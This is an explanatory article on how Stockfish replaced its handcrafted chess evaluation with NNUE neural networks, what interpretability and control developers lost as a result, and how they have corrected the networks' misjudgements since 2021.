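A low loss doesn't guarantee a strong engine. In *Pytorch NNUE training*, Gary Linscott, who started nnue-pytorch and posts as gladius, measured the loss of the best Stockfish network of the time and found it worse than he expected from the best player. He concluded that loss correlates with Elo but doesn't represent it, and called a better loss function a big open question. He also mentioned that another developer had just found a bug in the game results stored with the training data, which made every training run with λ below 1 a bit suspect. The bug hadn't stopped the trainer from running, because a network fits wrong targets as readily as right ones.

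So the developers compared networks by having them play games. Sobczyk took the version from his first stage that played best when each side could examine 20,000 positions per move, and trained it further. Game results therefore influence the final network even at λ = 1, because developers use them to decide which version to keep.

Developers can also adopt a change without knowing exactly why it works. In August 2026 a developer named tony switched to a different optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights, mainly so that training would take fewer resources. The new network was less sparse, with a smaller share of zeros, which slowed it down. It lost slightly more fast games than it won, but at the longest time limit it won 18,989 games and lost 18,641, and the developers adopted it. According to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*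 (2026), it is unclear exactly what caused either the lower sparsity or the apparent improvement in longer games.

### Where the targets came from

The first training targets came from Stockfish's own search. The Stockfish announcement of August 2020 describes a network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". cp4space explains that the classical version of Stockfish can provide these evaluations. The network has to predict, without searching, the score that the handcrafted evaluation would give several moves later. This is a better target than the handcrafted score of the position itself, because the search has already resolved captures and simple threats. But the score still comes from the handcrafted evaluation at the end of the line. If that evaluation undervalues a certain kind of attack, and the attack takes longer to succeed than the search depth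 covers, the target includes the error.

Developers could repeat the process by using an engine with the new network to score positions for training the next one. A reader called Exa commented under the cp4space article that, as far as they knew, all the base networks Stockfish used after August 2020 were trained this way. If so, even the first official network learned the handcrafted judgement indirectly, from an earlier network's scores. The May 2021 network was certainly trained this way, on 64 billion positions scored by the network it replaced.

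AlphaZero's network, by contrast, began with random weights and learned from the results of its games against itself, without using handcrafted scores at any point. The error for the value network, the part that predicts the result, was (z − v)², where z is the final result and v is the prediction. The final results were noisy targets because one blunder at move 60 gives the wrong target to every balanced position before it, and only a huge number of games averages this out. The results also depended on how well AlphaZero played at the time, so v estimated the result of a game between two copies of AlphaZero, which isn't quite the same as the result with perfect play.

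Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method using volunteers' computers, connected the two approaches by publishing its training data under an open licence. Its *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes an early experiment called lcfish, in which a contributor converted a few days' worth of the data and trained an NNUE network from scratch on the scores alone (λ = 1). Such a network could play inside Stockfish's search without having learned from Stockfish's handcrafted terms.

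Stockfish itself followed in June 2021, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021). For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish, according to the Stockfish release notes. Connor McMonigle wrote in the forum thread *NNUE training set generation* that most of the targets came from Leela. Leela's share kept growing. The Stockfish 18 notes mention over 100 billion positions of Leela evaluation data. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them, which kept each position but replaced its target.

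The source of the judgement therefore changed while the type of network stayed the same. In 2020 the training targets derived from terms that people had written. By 2026 they came from a much larger network, itself trained ultimately on the results of self-play. Someone who wants to know why Stockfish 19 rates a type of position highly may have to ask why Leela does, and Leela's evaluation has no list of terms either.

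### Threats and pawn pairs

While human judgement was disappearing from the training targets, the developers put more chess knowledge back into the inputs. Until November 2025 the basic inputs recorded only where pieces stood in relation to a king. If a white knight on f3 attacked a black pawn on e5, the network had one input for the knight and another for the pawn, and its later layers had to learn that the two together meant an attack.

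The threat inputs supply that relation directly. In the simplified definition from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), each input is a pair of pieces on particular squares and is true when the first piece attacks the second's square. The two pieces can be on the same side, in which case the first defends the second. When the knight goes from g1 to f3 on the first move, it stops protecting the pawn on e2 and starts protecting those on d2 and h2, while the pawns on e2 and g2 now protect the knight. The move also clears g1, so the rook on h1 now protects the bishop on f1. The old inputs remained alongside the new ones, so a move that once changed two inputs per king could now change many more.

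The idea had already worked in other engines, including Monty, Yukari and PlentyChess. Adapting it to Stockfish took more than half a year and a discussion of over 11,000 messages. In one of the slower tests, the new version won 7,417 games, lost 7,110 and drew 13,349, a gain of about 4 Elo. On ARM processors, a separate estimate of the gain was about 14 Elo.

The handcrafted evaluation also had a term for threats. A programmer decided that attacking a poorly defended piece was good and gave it a bonus, which tuning might then adjust. For a threat input in the learned evaluation, developers supply only the fact that a knight attacks a pawn, not which side benefits. Training determines how that fact affects the evaluation by setting a long row of weights, which later layers combine with everything else.

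Because people chose these relations, they could also remove them by name. In February 2026 the developers deleted every threat input in which the second piece was a king. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) records that this saved 13 megabytes and a little computation on each move. In the slower test the smaller network won 12,077 games and lost 11,881, so the inputs had not been worth keeping. Although much of the handcrafted evaluation dealt with attacks on the king, inputs for direct attacks on it probably added almost no information, because Stockfish doesn't use the network to evaluate positions in which a king is in check and searches further instead. The test didn't cover attacks on the squares around the king.

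In April 2026, the developers added an input for a pawn with another pawn directly in front of it, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832* (2026) explains. A pawn captures diagonally but moves straight ahead, so the original threat inputs missed the most common relation between opposing pawns, in which each blocks the other. The change gained between 1 and 2 Elo in the slower test, which took 123,756 games.

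Stockfish 19 then added "pawn-pair" features and removed more threat inputs as redundant. The release notes credit the pawn pairs with an increase in strength but don't define them, and they may cover more than the blocked pawns of April. As with Shannon's formula seventy-six years earlier, people chose to include how pawns stand in relation to one another, but they no longer set the value of each arrangement.

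## What could no longer be read or adjusted after the switch?

In June 2021 Stockfish still contained both evaluations, and anyone could type the command `eval` to see how each scored a position. On 19 June Tomasz Sobczyk, who had redesigned the network in May, extended the command's output. His commit message, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), includes an example in which the two evaluations favour different sides. The handcrafted evaluation gives −1.00, a pawn in Black's favour, and the network gives +1.54, about a pawn and a half in White's favour.

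It is Black's move. Each side has a queen, two rooks, two bishops and a knight, and Black has six pawns to White's five. White's queen is on d8, and only a bishop on e8 shields Black's king on g8 from it. The example shows how much a reader could learn from each evaluation, but not which one was right, because neither score involves any search and Sobczyk didn't add one.

### The handcrafted score

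For the handcrafted evaluation, the command printed a table of the thirteen terms. The figures below are White's total minus Black's, in pawns.

| Term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Imbalance | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| Pawns | +0.16 | +0.25 |
| Knights | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Bishops | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Rooks | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Queens | +0.27 | +0.07 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
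| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Winnable | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Total | −1.03 | −2.14 |

The rows add up to the totals, apart from rounding. Each side has lost only a knight and some pawns, so the blended score stays close to the middlegame total. Small final adjustments bring it to −1.00.

A chess player can dispute individual entries in this table. White's pieces are much more mobile, but Black has an extra pawn, stronger threats and two passed pawns, on b5 and h4. Someone who thinks the passed pawns are harmless can cross out the −0.79 and find that White is still behind in the middlegame column, at −0.24. Crossing out the threats as well brings the total to +0.22. So a player who prefers White's position has to reject at least two of the evaluation's judgements, and the table shows which ones are large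 enough to matter.

For most terms the command also printed separate figures for each side. King safety is −0.99 for White and −0.72 for Black, so the evaluation rated both kings unsafe, White's slightly more so. Black's queen on g6 gets a middlegame penalty of 0.27 because it is exposed to White's rook on g2, with one white pawn between them.

### The network's score

The command printed the network's evaluation in two parts. From White's side, they were −0.57 for "material", which comes through the direct path from the inputs to the output, and +2.12 for "positional", which comes from the small layers.

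This split helps to locate the disagreement. Both evaluations put White somewhat behind in material. Without material and imbalance, the handcrafted middlegame total is −0.09, which is nearly equal, while the network's positional part favours White by 2.12 pawns. The readout doesn't divide that advantage further. That advantage might reflect the white queen's closeness to Black's king, the mobility of White's pieces, the poor position of Black's queen, or some combination that chess players have no name for.

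The two labels are also less reliable than they look. The command printed the score this position would get at each of the network's eight stages. The position has 25 pieces, which puts it in stage 6.

| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (used) | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.46 | −0.55 | −0.48 | −0.40 | −0.57 | −3.38 |
| Positional | +1.46 | +0.68 | +1.72 | +1.80 | +1.77 | +2.00 | +2.12 | +2.00 |
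| Total for White | +1.13 | +0.43 | +1.25 | +1.25 | +1.29 | +1.60 | +1.54 | −1.37 |

At stage 7 the material part is −3.38, six times as large as at stage 6, and the total favours Black. The stage 7 values come from training on boards with at least 29 pieces, so Stockfish would never use them for this position. Still, the pieces are the same in every column, so "material" can't simply be a count of them, and a reader who took the label literally would have trouble explaining the last column.

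Stockfish's search didn't use +1.54 either. After some scaling, the final evaluation was +2.38, and neither part of the readout covers that step.

### Taking pieces off the board

Sobczyk's command also printed a value for each piece except the kings. Stockfish's code calculates it by taking the piece off the board, running the network again and subtracting:

value of a piece = score of the position − score without the piece

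It then puts the piece back and moves on to the next one. A positive value means the piece helps White, and a negative value means it helps Black.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | +12.4 | −5.04 |
| Rooks | +6.03 (g2), +4.81 (b1) | −4.02 (h5), −3.89 (b7) |
| Bishops | +4.79 (e3), +4.54 (e2) | −3.32 (g7), −1.62 (e8) |
| Knight | +3.71 | −4.82 |
| Pawns | +2.33 (e4), +1.54 (f3), +1.16 (a5), +0.55 (d5), +0.50 (g5) | −1.81 (a6), −1.19 (f7), −0.91 (b5), −0.84 (e7), +0.12 (e5), +1.17 (h4) |
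| Sum | +42.36 | −26.17 |

The method consists of making a change and measuring the response, so it needs no theory of what the network has learned. Some of the results make sense to a chess player. White's queen on d8 is worth more than twice as much as Black's queen, which suggests that it contributes a lot to White's advantage. Black's e5 pawn has a slightly negative value for Black, perhaps because it blocks the bishop on g7.

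The most surprising value belongs to the pawn on h4. The handcrafted evaluation rewards Black for this passed pawn, but according to the removal value, Black would be better off without it by more than a pawn. This is very weak evidence that the two evaluations treat passed pawns differently, because the network scored a position that could never occur in a game. Without the h4 pawn, Black's rook on h5 attacks White's king on h1 along the open file, but it is still Black's move, and White can't have left the king in check.

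The value for the bishop on e8 has a similar problem. Without the bishop, White's queen gives check to Black's king. That position is legal, but in a game Stockfish would search further instead of applying the network to it. The low value of 1.62 may therefore reflect how the network handles unfamiliar positions more than it reflects the bishop's importance. Each removal also leaves 24 pieces, which moves the position to stage 5 and a different set of small layers. The two stages differ by only 0.06 on the original position, but the values still include the effect of changing layers as well as the effect of removing a piece.

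The removal values add up to +16.19, more than ten times the score of +1.54. Leaving out the h4 pawn only lowers the sum to +15.02. The values would add up to the score if each piece made a fixed contribution, as in the material part of Shannon's formula, but here the pieces affect each other's value. Suppose a queen and a rook together have an attack worth 3 pawns, and neither can attack alone. Removing either one ends the attack, so the 3 pawns are counted twice and the sum is 6. If two pieces guard the same square and one guard is enough, both can appear worthless.

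The mismatch is even plainer in the starting position. In the example on the *UCI & Commands* page of Stockfish's wiki, the network gives White an advantage of 0.10, but the removal values add up to −7.19, which would put Black about seven pawns ahead. Every black piece has a larger value than its white counterpart. Black's queen, for example, is worth 8.99 and White's is worth 7.67, although the two sides differ only in that White moves first.

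Removal values for a handcrafted evaluation wouldn't add up either, since taking away a piece also changes mobility, threats and king danger. But the handcrafted evaluation had a table whose rows did add up, because the program calculated the score from them. For the network, developers had to construct a breakdown afterwards. Shapley values are one way to get shares that sum correctly. They average each piece's contribution over different orders of adding the pieces.

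### A quarter of the engine goes

In 2021 the table of terms already described a judgement that Stockfish used less and less. By July 2023, according to the commit message on NextChessMove, the handcrafted evaluation had only one job left, which was to score positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided. There its speed mattered more than its inaccuracies. The code still made up roughly 25% of Stockfish. The developers had kept it through five releases, partly because they thought it might suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but nothing had come of that. (The threat inputs of 2025 came by way of other engines' networks.)

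The developers measured the cost of deleting it in three matches of 100,000 games each.

| Wins without it | Losses | Draws | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,916 | 25,592 | 49,492 | −2.35 ± 1.1 |
| 25,010 | 25,512 | 49,478 | −1.74 ± 1.0 |
| 25,673 | 26,162 | 48,165 | −1.70 ± 0.9 |

All three margins of error exclude zero, so the loss of about 2 Elo was small but real. The developers accepted it in return for less code to maintain. They also hoped the gap would encourage someone to develop a faster, less accurate network for such positions.

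A participant in the GitHub discussion *About removal of classical evaluation* objected that the change would have failed the test Stockfish normally applies to simplifications, and said the project should have waited until the old code no longer added any Elo. Another participant pointed out that a second, smaller network had since taken over the old code's job and added more Elo. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release with that network.

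In the forum thread that Soszynski started about the removal, a user named Eduard compared two versions of his own engine that differed only in whether they still used the handcrafted code. In one position, the old version chose to capture a knight with the queen and, after 38 seconds, scored its position as almost three pawns behind. The new version found a different move within three seconds and scored the position as equal. Eduard picked the position himself, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happened, but it fits the developers' description of the old evaluation as fast and inaccurate.

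In May 2026 the developers also removed the small network, after two tests had shown a loss of about half an Elo point over 386,998 long games and about 3 points over 33,696 fast ones. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632* (2026), anematode, who wrote the change, explains that a second network meant more training and more code. The small network had also misjudged a fortress, a defensive set-up that holds a draw despite a large material deficit. The engine had used the small network for that position because of the deficit. The release notes for Stockfish 19 describe the network's removal as an improvement in positions where it had underperformed.

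Six days later Robert Nürnberg deleted a function called `simple_eval`, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944* (2026). Without the small network, the engine no longer needed it. When Stéphane Nicolet added the function in September 2023, one member of Soszynski's thread announced that the handcrafted evaluation was back, and another told him that he didn't understand the patch. The function only counted material and had no terms for king safety, mobility or anything else a player might want to question.

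The network's readout became shorter too. On 19 April 2026 a developer called sscg13 removed the piece values from the `eval` command and added output for both networks, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026). Anyone can still work out a piece's value, though less conveniently, by taking the piece off the board and evaluating the position again. *The REAL value of chess pieces*, by the developer of the browser extension LiChess Tools, describes a command that does this from outside the engine, without relying on the readout.

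### What users said they had lost

The longest argument in Soszynski's thread was about people who use engines to learn chess. Amchess, who signs as Andrea and develops the Stockfish derivative ShashChess, called removing the handcrafted evaluation a very bad idea. He agreed that the network was stronger, but he thought the handcrafted evaluation already beat any human, so its weakness relative to the network didn't matter to a human player. He said its dozen or so terms corresponded to the factors in strategy books, and a student could compare its scores with the network's to see where familiar principles stopped working. He also said he knew many grandmasters who found this useful.

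amchess also wanted a realistic way to weaken an engine. Stockfish's built-in handicap makes it play a weaker move with a certain probability, and he thought such random errors were useless for training. He preferred to switch off the evaluation terms that a player of a given level doesn't yet understand.

The forum member syzygy replied that he had never heard anyone call handcrafted evaluations human-like before Soszynski's thread. To him, they had always produced typical computer play, which improved every year. If the network won by breaking old strategic principles, he said, students could rewrite the textbooks. He also pointed out that Stockfish's handicap had never worked by disabling evaluation terms, and that old versions were still available.

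Later in Soszynski's thread, syzygy made the hardest point to answer, which was that standard Stockfish by then gave users no way to change the parameters of the handcrafted evaluation. Anyone who wanted to change them already needed a modified version, whose maintainer could keep the old code. Since nobody was developing the handcrafted evaluation any further, these users lost very little when it was removed from the official program. amchess replied that users of the official program had at least been able to turn the network off and play with the handcrafted evaluation alone.

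Both were right about that. Users lost the switch between the two evaluations, and with it the chance to compare them in one up-to-date program. They didn't lose control over the terms, because by then only people who modified the code could change them. In his last posts in Soszynski's thread, syzygy described the removal as a judgement call by the maintainers and guessed that it had been somewhat bitter for the developers who had worked hard on the old evaluation. He thought the built-in handicap survived because it was a small amount of code.

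Syzygy has the better case on whether the terms ever modelled human thought. Developers chose values that won games, and often set them by automatic tuning, which didn't account for how people think. But a term can still be useful for teaching if a student understands its name and can see its effect, and this was most of what amchess wanted.

His own engine, ShashChess, eventually dropped the handcrafted evaluation as well. When he updated it to match Stockfish 16.1, he announced in the thread *ShashChess* (2023) that the old evaluation and its handicap mode would move to a separate engine, Alexander, which had no network. He recommended Alexander as the only reference engine for players below the title of International Master.

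Alexander's *Handicap mode* describes how the terms change with the chosen rating. Below 2000, the engine leaves out pawn structure, passed pawns, imbalance and the winnable term. On Sobczyk's position, this would raise White's middlegame total from −1.03 to −0.19. Most of Black's advantage came from the extra pawn and the passed pawns, and only the extra pawn would still count. A user can also load a file that sets a percentage for each term, such as 80% for pawn structure in the middlegame. A network without such terms has no comparable setting.

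The documentation links each level to a historical school of chess, with beginners assigned to the Italian school of the sixteenth century. It presents this as a simulation of how players think but doesn't compare the engine's moves to those of real players. Switching off terms is only part of the handicap, because Alexander also limits its search depth and simulates human blunders. Networks can imitate people too. In Soszynski's thread, amchess himself mentioned Maia, a project that trains networks on games between humans, though he considered that approach much more time-consuming.

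Even a readable evaluation can be inconvenient to read. royb (2025), in *Shashchess*, asked how to see the breakdown of a score and learned that he had to type `eval` in a terminal window, because chess interfaces normally don't support the command. When amchess released Alexander 8.0 in March 2026 as a "Glass Box" engine, Blass (2026), in *ShashChess*, complained that it came with many files and no explanation of how to use them. Another user suggested printing the terms before and after a candidate move and comparing the two lists by hand, which he called cumbersome. amchess said he was working on it.

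Alexander's table also describes only Alexander's evaluation. Someone who uses it to understand a move by Stockfish 19 learns how a handcrafted evaluation scores the position, and may notice that the two engines disagree, but the table can't explain the network's score. This was already true in 2021, when both evaluations were in the same program and Sobczyk's thirteen rows explained the handcrafted score of −1.00 but not the network's +1.54.

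### What people can still do

The only official way for a user to change Stockfish's judgement now is to load a different network file. Stockfish's wiki lists settings for the search, memory and weaker play, but none for king safety or mobility. When somebody opened the network file in a text editor and found gibberish, the programmer H. G. Muller explained in *In what file I can find stockfish's evaluation?* that it was presumably a list of numbers, with no indication of how the engine uses them. He added that a compiled handcrafted evaluation would look much the same. But programmers had first written the handcrafted evaluation as readable code, with a name beside most of the numbers.

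Developers have more options, such as changing the network's inputs, its training data or the balance between its two parts, as Nicolet did in May 2021. But each change affects far more than one chess idea. The table compares what people could do with Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation and what they can do now that the network does all the evaluation.

| Operation | Result of the switch | What is left |
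|---|---|---|
| See how much each chess concept adds to a score | Lost outright | A split into two parts with approximate labels |
| Change the value of one concept in the code | Lost outright | Changes to inputs, training or the balance of the two parts |
| Compare both evaluations in the current version | Lost outright in 2023 | Running an older version or Alexander alongside |
| Predict a failure by reading the evaluation | Weakened | Noticing a missing input, such as castling rights in the 2020 network |
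| Trace a bad score to its cause | Weakened | Finding which network or stage produced it |
| Measure the effect of removing a piece | Unchanged, but no longer built in | Removing it by hand or with an outside tool |
| Switch terms off as a user of official Stockfish | Unchanged, since it was already impossible just before the switch | Modified engines such as Alexander |
| Get a score for any legal position | Unchanged | The same `eval` command |
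| Test a change by playing games | Unchanged | Fishtest |

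## How do developers correct a network that misjudges a position?

In February 2019, when Stockfish had only its handcrafted evaluation, it misjudged endings with two knights against a pawn. Two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king, but they sometimes can if the opponent still has a pawn, because a spare pawn move prevents stalemate. *Dev Builds » 20190221-1853* (Kurtbusch, 2019) added a rule for this ending. In 1,000 games from random positions of this type, the engine with the rule won 105, lost 27 and drew 868.

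Nobody can write such a rule into a network's weights. When the network misjudged a type of position, Stockfish's developers had to work around the error or train another network. They have done both several times since 2021.

### Handing positions back to the old evaluation

For almost three years, Stockfish used both a network and a handcrafted evaluation. In August 2020, soon after adding the network, the developers restricted it to positions where material was fairly balanced and left the rest to the faster handcrafted evaluation. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, this gained about 20 Elo. The developers did this for speed, but it also let them overrule the network by adding conditions under which the engine would ignore it.

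They added one on 15 April 2021, for an ending called the wrong rook pawn. Suppose White has a bishop that moves on dark squares and a pawn on the a-file, and Black has only a king. The pawn has to reach a8, a light square, to become a queen, so if the black king gets there first, the bishop can never drive it out. As Lichess' *Two Chances to Prove that You are Actually Smarter than Stockfish!* explains, Black draws by moving the king from a8 to b8 and back.

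The network couldn't recognise this draw, according to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Use classical eval for Bishop vs Pawns*. Stockfish therefore sometimes exchanged away an advantage and reached a position it could no longer win. According to the message, these endings are standard in chess analysis, so anyone studying endgames with the engine could have run into the problem. Programmers had long known about it, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists forum threads on engines and the wrong bishop from 2003 and 2004.

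The patch switched to the handcrafted evaluation whenever one side had a king, a bishop and pawns and the other had a king and pawns. The developers tested it for gains on a collection of endgame positions, and used their usual openings to check that it did no harm. Chess Engines Diary reports gains of 1.65 Elo over 33,232 games and 0.92 Elo over 159,056.

This fix was broader than the fault. As described, the condition didn't depend on the colour of the bishop or the file of the pawn, so Stockfish also stopped using the network in bishop endings that the network may have judged well. The fix was possible only because Stockfish still contained an evaluation that accounted for the draw.

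Over the next two years the developers went back to using the network for these positions. On 12 April 2022, Topologist (2022) made the engine use the network in endgames with few pieces at search depths of nine or less (*Dev Builds » 20220412-1543*). The slower of two tests ended with 17,784 wins, 17,454 losses and 31,850 draws, a gain of nearly 2 Elo. In September, peregrineshahin (2022) simplified the rule for using the handcrafted evaluation to depend only on the number of pieces and on whether one side had a decisive advantage in material and piece placement (*Dev Builds » 20220927-0554*). That left no separate condition for bishop endings, and in July 2023 the developers removed the handcrafted evaluation entirely.

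Neither Topologist's message nor the one in NextChessMove about the final removal mentions the wrong rook pawn. Later networks may have learned from more data that these endings are draws, or the search may have become good enough to find the draw. The match results don't show which happened, and they don't rule out that the fault came back in some positions.

### A bishop in the corner

In Chess960, unlike in ordinary chess, a bishop can start in the corner. A white bishop on a1 can only move along the diagonal through b2, where White has a pawn. If that pawn can't move, the bishop is trapped.

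On 19 March 2021, Vizvezdenec (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210319-1058*, explained that the network had not trained on Chess960 games and so didn't know how serious this was. The handcrafted evaluation already had a term for it. Vizvezdenec took that term and added it to the network's score:

evaluation = network's score + cornered bishop term

The test took place outside Fishtest because Fishtest didn't support Chess960 at the time. In 10,000 games from Chess960 starting positions, the version with the term won 2,226, lost 993 and drew 6,781, a gain of about 40 Elo. In a separate match of 30,560 ordinary games, it won 2,701 and lost 2,636, so the extra check did no measurable harm there.

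In the forum thread *SF just got +40 ELO patch!* (Uski, 2021), a member called Modern Times wrote that Stockfish 13 had underperformed for them at Chess960. Uski relayed results from two outside testers, one of whom measured the patch's improvement at 6 Elo and the other at 40.

Eight days after the patch, mstembera simplified the term and made both evaluations use the same version (*Dev Builds » 20210327-1603*, 2021). In 40,000 Chess960 games with the network, the old and new versions' win totals differed by one.

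This repair resembles handcrafted evaluation more than the others do. The term has a name and covers one pattern, and a developer can change its value or delete it without affecting anything else. But adding it did not improve the network's own evaluation of cornered bishops. The term also corrected only a pattern that someone had already described, while shuffled starting positions contain many arrangements of kings, rooks and knights that were rare or absent in the network's training data.

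### Training on the missing positions

The developers next added such positions to the training data. In the final round of training a network in 2022, they mixed a significant share of Double Fischer Random Chess (DFRC) positions into their previous best data, which came mostly from Leela. DFRC shuffles each side's pieces separately, so it has 960 × 960 = 921,600 starting positions, including the symmetrical ones, compared with 960 in Chess960.

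Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* reports four matches of 10,000 games each against the previous version.

| | Faster games | Slower games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess960 | +29.8 ± 3.4 Elo | +16.2 ± 2.5 Elo |
| DFRC | +55.3 ± 3.9 Elo | +40.9 ± 3.0 Elo |

In ordinary chess, the new network won 8,007 of the slower games, lost 7,749 and drew 13,108, a gain of about 3 Elo. It passed the tests there only after developers slightly adjusted the scaling of its scores.

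The developers had also changed the loss function for this network, and the matches measured both changes together. They credited the Chess960 and DFRC gains to the new data. The results support this, because there is no obvious reason a better loss function alone would help so much more when the pieces start on unusual squares. The release notes for Stockfish 15.1 also link gains of up to 50 Elo in DFRC to the extended training data.

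With this method, developers only needed to know that a class of positions was missing, and didn't have to list what the network was getting wrong. But nobody can tell by looking at the network what it learned from those positions. It may now penalise a cornered bishop correctly, or it may have gained its 41 Elo from other patterns and still misjudge cornered bishops. Finding out would take a test on cornered bishops, which the four matches weren't designed to be.

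The developers have since removed the added term, and Stockfish's code from early 2026 applies no Chess960 rule to the network's score. The most likely explanation is that the new data made the term redundant, but it is unclear when they removed it and what test they used.

### Changing the number after the network

Some faults occur because the network's inputs leave out relevant information. The inputs describe only where the pieces stand, not how close the game is to a draw under the fifty-move rule. The network therefore gives the same score to a position just after a capture and to an identical position one move away from the draw, however much data it trained on.

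On 30 January 2021, a Stockfish patch made the evaluation shrink as the fifty-move count rose (Nicolet, 2021, *Dev Builds » 20210130-1220*). The same patch gave the attacking side a small bonus for keeping more pawns on the board, which led to more closed positions and a higher risk that Stockfish would move its pieces back and forth without making progress. The shrinking was partly a response to this risk. Because a pawn move resets the count to zero, a shrinking score would make the search look sooner at pawn moves that open the position. In 199,768 slow games, the patched version won 7,695 and lost 7,191, but the test measured the two changes together.

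By early 2026 Stockfish put the network's output through several such steps. The code first combines the network's material part (A) and positional part (B) and measures how far apart they are:

N = (125A + 131B) / 128

C = |A − B|

The developers call C complexity. A large value reduces the network's score slightly and increases a second quantity, optimism (O):

N′ = N × (1 − C/18,236)

O′ = O × (1 + C/476)

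Optimism comes from the search, which sets it anew before each round of deepening. The code then blends the two, using a measure of how much material is left on the board (M), and shrinks the result according to the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move (h):

v = (N′ × (77,871 + M) + O′ × (7,191 + M)) / 77,871

final score = v × (1 − h/199)

Suppose A is 100, B is 300, M is 10,000 and O is 50, in internal units. Then N is about 405 and C is 200, so N′ is about 400 and O′ is about 71, and the blend is 467. If the last move was a capture, h is 0 and the score stays at 467. After 60 half-moves without a capture or pawn move, the score falls to about 326, and just before the draw at 100 half-moves it is about half of 467. This reduction never brings the score to zero, and the search handles the draw itself.

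As a last step, Stockfish caps the score so that an estimate is never mistaken for a proven result. It reserves scores beyond the cap for wins and losses that it has established with tablebases, which are databases of solved endgames, or by finding a forced checkmate.

A programmer can read all these steps and work through them by hand, which nobody can usefully do with the network's weights. But the steps apply to every position alike, so the fifty-move step also shrinks the score when one side is slowly carrying out a winning plan that needs thirty quiet moves.

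They can also make the engine's output harder to interpret. In September 2022, a patch by atumanian (*Dev Builds » 20220917-0713*) simplified the formulas for optimism and a related quantity called trend. As a side effect, it removed parameters that had made the relation between the displayed score and the expected result asymmetric. When a user types `eval`, the program sets optimism to zero, so in the example the user would see the equivalent of about 451, although the search was using 467.

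### Learning from the search

Each of these repairs required someone to describe what the network got wrong. Correction history, which Stockfish took from an engine called Caissa, requires much less description. While the engine searches, it compares the evaluation of a position with the score it gets by looking further ahead. If the evaluation is repeatedly too high for positions with a certain pawn structure, the engine lowers it for other positions with that structure.

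Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* describes a program that keeps a running number for each pawn structure. Every suitable search result moves that number up or down, and deeper searches move it further. The program leaves out some results that come from captures, presumably because they reflect a passing tactic more than the pawns. It divides the number by 32 before adding it to the evaluation and limits the correction to 32 units in either direction. A single search result can account for at most half of that.

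Suppose a blocked pawn structure makes attacks fail, and the search keeps finding that such positions are 60 units worse than the network's score. A network score of +100 will then be gradually corrected towards +68 and no further, because the correction is limited to 32 units. This limit leaves part of the error in place, but it also means a misleading run of results can't do much damage. In the slower test, the first version won 24,626 games, lost 24,178 and drew 48,618, a gain of between 1 and 2 Elo.

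Developers soon found other ways to group positions. On 9 September 2024, Shawn Xu added a table based on the material on the board (*Dev Builds » 20240909-1543*). Eight days later, Xu added three more, for major pieces, minor pieces and everything except pawns (*Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*). In October, Tutkun added one based on the last two moves (*Dev Builds » 20241012-1430*). By May 2026, the developers had merged several of these tables into one, and tobi437a deleted leftover code (*Dev Builds » 20260519-1642*).

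The corrections can also indicate where the evaluation is unreliable. Stockfish often stops examining a line when the evaluation is far enough above the score it needs. In January 2025, a change by Monroe (2025, *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*) made the required margin depend on the correction history, so that the engine would stop less readily where the evaluation had proved unreliable. The first test took 545,504 games to establish a gain of less than 1 Elo.

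These tables also have settings, which people can still question one at a time. In December 2024, pb00067 (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20241208-1852*, noticed that one correction had a weight of 122 for one colour and 185 for the other. There is no chess reason for this difference, and the network treats both colours alike, so the weights looked odd even without test games. The patch replaced both with 154, and the engine played no worse in two tests.

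The release notes for Stockfish 18 attribute much better detection of stalemates and evaluation of fortresses to correction history and other refinements, but give no figures. Correction history has a weakness, which is that it depends on the search to expose the network's error. In an ending with the wrong rook pawn, the search may look twenty moves ahead and still find White a bishop and a pawn up, with the same mistaken score from the network. The search's score then matches the network's original score, so correction history makes no adjustment.

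### A second network

On 7 January 2024, Linmiao Xu used code by mstembera to add the kind of fast network that the developers had hoped for when they removed the handcrafted evaluation. According to the commit message, which Bandihole reprinted in *Dual NNUE-new leaf in Stockfish dev*, Xu trained it only on positions with a large difference in material. Stockfish gained about 2 Elo at both time limits, roughly what it had lost from the removal.

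The new network was much smaller than the main one. In Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, a later file from the program's code, it has 128 sums for each king, against 3,072 in the main network. It was also so specialized that when Xu made it play whole games on its own, it was 318 Elo weaker than a network of the same size trained on ordinary data. Its usefulness therefore depended on Stockfish sending it the right positions.

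Stockfish chose between its small and main networks by counting material. If one side was far enough ahead, the small network gave the score. That rule goes wrong when a large material advantage isn't worth much, so a June 2024 change by Linmiao Xu (*Dev Builds » 20240601-1756*) combined a new threshold with a second check. In the version from early 2026, Stockfish used the small network when the material difference exceeded 962 units. If the resulting score was within 277 units of equality, Stockfish discarded it and evaluated the position with the main network instead.

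The second check helped only when the small network scored the position as close. In a fortress, the small network could wrongly give one side a large advantage, and then the main network never evaluated the position. Adding the small network for speed had introduced new errors, and the check meant to correct them depended on that same network's score.

Some users disliked the small network from the start. In Bandihole's thread, Jouni Uski reported that the new version solved fewer test positions than Stockfish 16 and was worse at finding checkmates. Another member replied sarcastically that collections of test positions might have nothing to do with engine development.

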